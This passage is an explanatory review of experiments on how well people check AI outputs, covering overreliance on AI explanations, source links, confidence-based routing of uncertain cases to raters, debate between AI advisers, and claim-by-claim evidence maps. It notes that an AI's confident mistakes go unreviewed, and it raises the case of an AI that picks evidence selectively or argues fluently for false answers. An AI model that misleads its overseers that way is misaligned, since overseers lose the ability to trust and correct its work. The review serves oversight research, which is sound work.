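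Readers with explanations accepted synthesized answers most often, and readers with passages accepted them least often. A likely reason for the low acceptance with passages is that three paragraphs will often contain a study's location but not every threat the article mentions. Suppose the AI lists fire, logging and feral cats, and the passages mention only fire and logging. The reader can't tell whether the AI made up the threat from cats or the search formula missed the paragraph about it. Rejecting the answer is reasonable but will sometimes be a mistake. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and offer a similar explanation as speculation. If the explanation is right, passages help less with synthesized answers, which overseers most need help checking because single facts are usually easy to check.

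Readers were less confident about synthesized answers, so they noticed that these were harder. But the type of aid made no difference to confidence, either overall or for synthesized answers. An overseer who has missed 60% of the errors may therefore feel as sure as one who has missed 20%. A manager deciding which judgments to recheck would want to know whether readers hesitated over the wrong answers they accepted, but average confidence can't show this.

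Readers who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other readers trusted the article or the passages, but they put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The researchers suggest that people who accepted most of the answers may have concluded that the AI was usually right.

### How far the CSIRO results go

The participants were members of the public who read popular articles and had no stake in the quality of the data. A professional curator would know where a paper normally reports its methods and might be harder to persuade. The researchers also excluded articles on which participants seemed not to have used their aid, and replaced participants who seemed not to have used it on two or more of the three articles. The results therefore describe people who looked at the supporting material, which many people won't do at work.

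The prompt probably made the explanations more harmful than they had to be. A model asked to find reasons the answer might be wrong could have exposed some of the errors.

The study also had no group that saw the answers without any aid, so it is unclear how much the explanations misled people and how much they failed to provide evidence. Readers given passages or explanations couldn't open the article and had to guess when they had doubts.

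### Adding links to an explanation

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four versions: alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, and with both an explanation and links.

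The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory. They wrote 32 from facts in two National Geographic Kids books, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. They got the explanations by asking ChatGPT-4o why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

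| What came with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) | Minutes spent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links alone made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, which is what an overseer needs. People also spent half a minute longer on wrong answers that came with links, and 45 wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when the linked pages contradicted it.

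The detection rates are low partly because the questions were misleading. Given a bare answer, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (78.2%) than when it was right (67.2%). The comparisons between rows are more useful than the rates. Adding an explanation to a bare answer lowered error detection by less than five points. In the CSIRO experiment, the explanation group was more than 30 points below both groups that had evidence. Much of that gap may therefore come from the missing evidence rather than from the explanation persuading people. Persuasion probably accounts for some of it, because Si and colleagues' fact-checkers did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help at all.

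Adding an explanation to the links lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 6.5 points when the AI was right. On these figures, links alone would give higher overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time. But an overseer would catch about a quarter fewer errors with the explanation than without it. All three additions also made people more confident in their answers to questions the AI got wrong, and most of those answers were still wrong.

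### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The one about Brazil says that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gives populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't.

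That supports Si and colleagues' finding that contradictions help people reject wrong explanations, but even with a contradiction in front of them, about seven in ten people gave the wrong answer. The texts were under 180 words, and spotting the mistake about Brazil takes only a rough division. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may just have been easier. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, which seems worth trying.

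### Most people don't click

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Even those who clicked were still wrong 63% of the time in these cases, although the pages were mostly accurate. Presumably people often didn't find the relevant sentence, or didn't look for long.

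Kim and colleagues' participants checked sources more often when someone was watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud on video calls while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources in 63.8% of the cases where they had them, compared with 25.8% in the main experiment. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Although judging accuracy was their whole task, the students clicked on only about 12% of references even for the chatbot with the highest click rate.

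Sources that nobody opens can still make an answer look better, but the effect seems to be small. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, some with source icons or confidence labels that nobody could click on. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. No two types of label differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. One wrong answer recommended starting a blood pressure drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The experiment measured first impressions, so we can't tell from it what people would do with sources they could open.

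Making the evidence easier to reach may matter more. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents on the same screen as each AI verdict, and participants could open them with a click. Of 208 online workers, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three never opened any. Some participants also saw an explanation that quoted the documents and argued for the verdict. They followed 39.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 35.5% for people who saw no explanation, but the effect of explanation type was not significant.

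With 69 people in each of those groups, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point drop in the use of wrong verdicts to a 12-point rise. Moderate harm is therefore possible, but a gap close to the size of the CSIRO one would be surprising. Explanations did reduce reading. Among people without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those whose explanation argued for the verdict.

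Participants may have opened documents so often partly because of the task. They had up to five minutes per claim, and the researchers had told them that the evidence was reasonably reliable. Instead of rejecting a verdict, they could choose to "do more research" without having to do any. An overseer with a hundred more outputs to check would probably choose that option less often.

### When the source seems to agree

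Kim's participants had better sources than many users get. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated reports that 14 models wrote with citations. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked, but the models' scores for whether the cited pages supported the claims ranged from 24% to 77%. Readers who only check that a link opens and is about the right subject will therefore miss many unsupported claims; to catch them, they have to compare the claim with the text.

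Even experts can get that comparison wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 medical questions each, first alone. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Unlike Kim's participants, they couldn't ignore the sources, because they had to rate them.

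The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician had started out right and the AI was wrong. Of these, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it.

These numbers are small, and the direction of causation is unclear. A source that seemed to support the AI may have changed a physician's mind, or a physician already convinced by the AI's answer may have read the source generously. Chanda and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by giving physicians the same wrong answer with randomly assigned sources, some that appear to support it and some that clearly don't.

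## Raters checking chatbot claims with ten kinds of display

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), online workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The workers could search the web regardless of what the AI showed them, unlike the CSIRO readers who saw only an explanation. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study used their majority verdict as the answer key.

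The study involves two AI systems. Gemini wrote the sentences, and a separate AI fact-checker judged them. The fact-checker worked in five steps, which are easiest to follow with an example, the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C:

1. It split the sentence into separate claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs.
2. It searched the web for each claim.
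3. It picked out word-for-word quotes, such as one saying that adults need 40 mg a day and another that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
4. It explained what the quotes implied for each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

Jain and colleagues ran the fact-checker 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the score ranged from 50% to 100%.

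### Sending the uncertain cases to people

The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while human raters working without its help judged 75.1% correctly. Taking a majority vote among the raters improved their accuracy, but they were still less accurate than the AI. Based on these figures, there seems to be no reason to involve people.

But the AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low, and people's accuracy fell less on the same sentences. The researchers therefore accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote otherwise.

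| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | not used |

The gain over the AI alone is the share of sentences sent to people, multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

- Combined accuracy = 87.7% + (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%

This is an example of *complementarity*, in which people and AI together judge better than either does alone. The researchers chose 62% because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

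A more serious weakness for an overseer is that the rule sends only uncertain cases to people, so it doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences where its confidence was above 62%, which no person saw.

### The ten displays

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people check the 280 uncertain sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They assigned a separate group of about 72 raters to each of ten conditions. Every display with quotes also included the search results.

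| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI help | – | – |
| 2. Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| 3. Quotes | Helped | No clear effect |
| 4. Quotes and reasoning | Helped | No clear effect |
| 5. Quotes, reasoning and confidence | Helped | No clear effect |
| 6. Verdict | Helped | No clear effect |
| 7. Verdict and confidence | Helped | Hurt |
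| 8. Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | Helped | Hurt |
| 9. Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Helped | Hurt |
| 10. Two opposing cases, each with quotes, reasoning and verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The percentages for three of these conditions show the trade-off:

| Raters' accuracy | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
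| Quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts benefited most from it when it was right. But when it was wrong, they did about 16 points worse than people with no help, which is overreliance. Showing quotes helped less when the AI was right but didn't cause this harm when it was wrong.

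A likely reason is that raters who see only quotes have to reach their own verdict. A rater who reads that adults need 40 mg and that strawberries contain 58.8 mg still has to decide whether the sentence is accurate, and may notice that the quotes aren't enough to tell. When the display includes a verdict, the rater can just agree with it. The displays carried warnings that the verdicts could be wrong and the evidence misleading, but these didn't prevent overreliance.

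A bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this either. In a follow-up, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, so the bonus seems to have made them try harder. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

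The evidence against showing verdicts with reasoning is therefore strong, but the evidence that quotes improve accuracy is weaker. Quotes were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but the researchers tested nine displays. Even if none of them worked, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one did this well by luck. Quotes were also not significantly better than most of the other displays. The data don't rule out a loss of three or four points on wrong verdicts, so "did not hurt" is imprecise.

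The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If raters behaved as in the table, reasoning and verdicts would give higher overall accuracy than quotes once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences. A company that tested displays on all its cases could easily pick the wrong one for the cases it sends to people.

Raters took longer per sentence with every kind of AI help than without it, and they took longest with search results alone.

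### Good evidence behind a wrong verdict

To measure overreliance, the researchers sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right. They did this even for raters who never saw the verdict, which makes the result for quotes harder to interpret.

Suppose the AI fact-checker finds both strawberry quotes but gets the arithmetic wrong and calls the sentence inaccurate. The study counts this as a case where the AI was wrong, but a rater who saw only the quotes would have good evidence and should get the answer right by trusting it. The AI might also quote an unreliable website that misleads everyone who reads it. The 64.0% for quotes mixes both kinds of case, so it doesn't show whether raters can recognize bad evidence. They may have received good evidence more often than the verdicts suggest.

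Jain and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They could address it by having experts mark each set of quotes as sufficient, insufficient or misleading, then scoring raters separately on each kind. This matters a lot for overseers because an AI system that chooses evidence badly or selectively could be more dangerous than one that reasons badly from good evidence.

The scores also don't show how often raters caught Gemini's mistakes, and that rate could differ quite a lot between displays with the same accuracy.

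### Practised raters

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the quotes condition with 264 people. The majority vote was right for 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. This was significantly better than the 89.3% achieved with unassisted raters.

However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so many of the 264 had practised. The 89.3% came from the first round, when the task was new. A third round gives a fairer comparison, because it tested people with and without help at the same time:

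| Third round, combined with the AI | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 90.3% |
| Quotes | 90.5% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

By then, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotes no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. At least half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice.

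The researchers conclude that people need different kinds of help as they get better at a task. This is plausible, since a skilled rater can find good sources without the AI but can still be talked out of a correct answer. However, the third round can't fully separate learning from selection, because weaker raters may have stopped coming back. Either way, what a new reviewer learns over the next few months shouldn't be attributed to the display that helped them at the start.

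### People with AI compared with AI alone

Complementarity, where a human and an AI together do better than either alone, is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

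| People with AI, compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two working alone did better than both together. One experiment in the analysis used the same procedure for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

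This helps explain why the DeepMind rule worked. The AI was better than people over all 1,918 sentences, and combining the two usually fails when that is the case. But people were better on the 280 sentences that the confidence score marked as uncertain, so adding their judgment there helped.

The meta-analysis also found that showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. These displays could still do harm, because the pooled scores average over the AI's right and wrong answers. In the DeepMind study, showing reasoning and verdicts also barely changed overall accuracy, but it greatly changed which sentences people got wrong, and overseers care about that effect.

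In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis that covers generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers made small checks. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that included AI alone). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone. This would be expected if explanations make people follow an AI that is usually right, but the analysis compares different experiments, so it can't establish the cause.

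### A probability without evidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements from a database built on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw only GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned a bonus for each correct answer.

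Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI (73.3%), but not always on the same statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They fell short mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found or thought they knew. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

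This result is compatible with DeepMind's, even though people here relied on the AI too little rather than too much. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over right and wrong predictions, and people can ignore too much good advice while still following some bad advice. Agarwal and colleagues also showed people no argument that could persuade them.

People put in less effort when the AI was more confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. In a second experiment, showing the estimates reduced three measures of effort, including time and use of the search link, by roughly a tenth compared with not showing them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the quality of people's own information hardly changed on average, except where the AI was confident that a statement was false. On those statements, people's own information would have led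 them to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. This exception is a problem for oversight because an AI's confident mistakes are the ones that most need an independent check.

The second experiment also compared ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
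| AI when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases produced nearly all of the benefit, and showing people the estimate for the cases they received added an insignificant 0.2 points. Quotes also added 0.2 points in the third DeepMind round. How the work is divided may matter more than what people see, at least for overall accuracy.

### When the AI improves

Both studies used models that are now much weaker than the leading ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone matched the database's labels 86.4% of the time. Having people decide the 13.9% of statements where Sol's confidence was lowest would raise this by only 0.4 points, and having them decide every statement would lower it to 83.0%.

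Even the 0.4 points may be an overestimate. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. Measuring whether people can improve on an AI is harder when the labels are less reliable than the AI.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the DeepMind approach on harder and more varied questions, including some that required reading long documents or detecting deception. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also led this one. GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9% on 952 test questions, and sending some of them to people raised the score to 69.3%. The study was much too small to show whether a gain of that size is real.

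The approach needs questions where people beat the AI, and a way to find them. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. Even on a set of questions chosen for low AI confidence, unassisted people scored 28.4% and the AI scored 37.7%.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these questions, with a short explanation of each. People's overall accuracy rose to 38.3%. It rose 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. People tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct.

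Some evidence suggested that people and the AI notice different things. In one set of deception cases, people did slightly better than the AI, catching attempts at social manipulation while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. But the participants were members of the public, and experts might have added more on the technical questions.

### Two advisers instead of one

The two opposing cases in the DeepMind study are a simple form of *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. An AI explanation of a wrong answer is much like the argument a consultant makes when assigned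 the wrong answer.

Early experiments asked judges reading-comprehension questions about texts they couldn't read in full. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than consultancy when only the debaters could read the text. They used human debaters, hiring half of New York University's debate team. Julian Michael reports in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges were also better calibrated with debate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges.

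Hiding the text from judges gives debate an advantage, because the debate is their only way to learn what the text contains. When judges have the same information as the debaters, debate hasn't consistently done better than having the judges answer directly.

Newer experiments have tested debate on real-world facts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. GPT-4o played the advisers, cited sources, and answered questions over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

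The average for the single adviser combines two large, opposite effects, which can be calculated from the published counts. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. A single adviser would therefore give higher accuracy than debate if it were right more than about 70% of the time. Testing an adviser that is wrong half the time is a sensible way to prepare for an untrustworthy AI, but it makes one-sided advice look worse than it would be in everyday use.

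Judges' confidence also matched outcomes more closely with debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with two advisers debating and 0.335 with a single adviser. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time, which is uninformative, would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that with debate and worse with a single adviser.

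Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, advised by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise after debate was statistically significant. But the debate group happened to start lower, and the percentages fit groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the final nine-point gap between them could easily be chance.

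In the DeepMind study, by contrast, debate didn't help raters. Those who saw arguments for both answers scored 64.9% on the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% for those with no help. They didn't overrely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it when it was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest display, raters couldn't question the two sides, and the model hadn't been trained to argue for both answers. Raters spent about four minutes on each sentence, while Rahman's judges spent about eleven on each claim.

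The judges also started from different baselines. Rahman's and Carro's judges gave their first answers from memory, so almost any accurate information could improve them. Unassisted DeepMind raters had already searched the web, so debate had to add something to that research. That is a harder test and closer to the position of an overseer who can open the sources. Neither of the newer debate experiments included a comparison group that saw the same sources without the arguments, so their judges might have done just as well by reading the evidence.

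## Researchers using claim-by-claim evidence maps

Overseers who can open the sources still have to find the right passage, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. A claim-by-claim evidence map does part of the search in advance. It splits a text into separate claims and shows each one beside the passage that supports it, or shows that none was found.

### How PaperTrail builds its map

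Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a map of this kind for researchers who question a chatbot about a set of scientific papers. The software works in three stages:

1. *Splitting the papers.* Before anyone asks a question, a language model goes through each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims. Each claim has to be a single statement that makes sense on its own and that someone could check. The software then attaches the sentences from the paper that are closest to it in meaning.
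2. *Splitting the answer.* When the chatbot replies, a model breaks the reply into claims in the same way, along with any evidence the reply gives for them.
3. *Matching.* The software selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question, and the model pairs them with claims in the reply that mean the same thing.

The reader sees teal cards for paper claims that the reply includes and red cards for relevant claims that it leaves out. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the reply includes. The software also flags evidence in the reply that doesn't resemble anything in the selected passages.

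Unlike ordinary links, the red cards can point to omissions, but their reliability depends on the list of claims behind them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested how well the software extracts claims, using 50 passages from each of two collections that already had lists of claims. *Precision* is the share of extracted claims that matched one on the list, and *recall* is the share of listed claims that the software found.

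| Test passages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs from papers, with claims listed by an older AI model | 69% | 62% |
| Biomedical abstracts, with claims marked by people | 63% | 88% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because the people had marked whole sentences while PaperTrail often splits a sentence into several claims, and most of the unmatched claims turned out to be valid. Recall matters more here, because a claim the software never extracts from a paper can't appear on a red card, and the reader may conclude that nothing is missing. Even on the abstracts, the software missed about one in eight of the claims people had marked.

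The evaluation tested extraction but not matching, so it is unclear how often the map pairs the wrong claims. The software flags unsupported evidence using a similarity score, with a cut-off the researchers chose using five examples. Such scores mostly reflect subject matter, so a sentence on the right topic with the wrong number could easily pass. A flag can also be a false alarm if the software overlooked the supporting passage.

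### Less trust, but no more editing

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars missions. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against a critical reviewer. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft. For the other, they used ordinary source links, which showed the original passage when they clicked on a sentence in the chatbot's reply.

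| Average | Source links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail, although both versions ran the same model. Yet they kept just as much of the draft. The researchers measured reliance by edit distance, which is roughly

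- Reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

Common words such as "the" don't count toward the score. Suppose a draft gives the wrong crew size for a Mars base. If one person corrects only that number, the edited draft scores about 0.99. If another person rewrites half the sentences for style but leaves the wrong number in, it might score 0.6. By this measure the second person relied on the AI less, but the first did the better job of oversight. Nobody graded the edited drafts, so the study doesn't show how many errors people caught with either version.

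The map also covered the chatbot's replies, not the draft participants were editing. To check a sentence in the draft, they had to ask the chatbot about it and then inspect the map of its reply. A map of the draft itself might have had more effect.

Participants were also short of time. The researchers advised spending about 20 minutes on each draft, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, though it answered ready-made ones instantly. Participants sent about four messages per draft, so anyone who wrote all their own questions would have waited about six minutes. More than half of the participants mentioned the time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered.

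The 26 participants were left after the researchers excluded 12 of the original 38 for rushing through without using the tools, typing gibberish, or saying that delays had kept them from engaging. Those exclusions are reasonable in a test of a display, but an employer would have to plan for reviewers who rush.

### When checking is worth the effort

It may seem odd that people who trusted the model less didn't edit more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an explanation based on checking cost. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. In a simple version of this account, a person checks when

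- chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × harm avoided > effort of checking

Suppose one claim in 20 is wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error takes three hours to fix later. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 180 = 7.2 minutes of rework. It is worth doing if a good link lets the reader find the passage in two minutes, but not if finding it takes ten. If a better model gets only one claim in 100 wrong, a check saves 1.4 minutes on average, and even a two-minute check is no longer worthwhile. Evidence views therefore have to get faster to use as models improve, or people will check less.

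This behavior is sensible if the reader would be harmed by a mistake, but overseers often wouldn't be. A reviewer who approves a faulty medical summary may lose nothing, and so has reason to check it much less than the patient would want.

PaperTrail seems to have raised people's estimate of the chance of an error, but it didn't make checking easy, and nobody was going to use the edited drafts. On this account, people had little reason to change their behavior. But such a theory can explain almost any result afterwards, so it needs experiments that directly vary the effort of checking and the consequences of missing an error.

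### Mazes with a visible mistake

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five such experiments with 731 online participants. In the basic task, people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

- *Harder task.* On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where solving the maze alone takes a long time, it reduced the number.
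- *Harder explanation.* Other participants got the same route in words ("left, left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted route, and did no better than people with no explanation.
- *More obvious mistake.* In a version where the route turned blue after crossing a wall, 15 people accepted none of the wrong suggestions.
- *Higher reward.* People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

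In the fifth experiment, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

The zero result comes from only about 45 judgments, so the true rate could be several percent. The comparison between words and highlighting is the most useful for designers, because both groups had the same information and differed only in how much effort it took to use. It suggests that taking readers to the exact sentence is better than telling them which page to look on.

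Every wrong route in the mazes contained a decisive error that anyone could see by tracing it. Wrong answers from a language model are rarely this easy to expose, since a model can argue fluently for a false claim without making such an obvious error. This may be why a bonus helped with the mazes but didn't stop Jain and colleagues' raters from following wrong verdicts that came with reasons.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. In their view, it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. For example, a sentence from a trusted source can settle a factual question, but highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review negative only shows what influenced the AI. People still have to judge the review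 themselves.

Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such benefit. The remaining three did, but showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation produced the benefit too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were published. It would be more convincing if independent raters who didn't know the results made those judgments.

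They also point out that checks can work in only one direction. A legal route proves that an exit works, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that no legal route exists. Evidence maps have the same limitation. One passage can confirm a claim, but somebody has to search all the source material to confirm that a claim has no support or that a summary leaves nothing out.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

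Instead of making checks cheaper, designers can make it harder to skip them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 online workers. The task was to look at a photo of a meal, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replace it with something similar in flavor but low in carbohydrates. Some people had no AI. Others saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, with or without a note when the AI was unsure. The researchers compared these with three designs meant to make people think:

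- People decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases they would have handled better alone. Only one design made people decide first, so the combined result can't show how much deciding first contributes.

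Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people follow correct suggestions less often, so people may have become more sceptical without getting better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

An experiment on language models that Bo, Wan and Anderson published in 2025 had a similar outcome. As Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe it, withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but it often took people more time and didn't reliably make them better at judging when to rely on the model.

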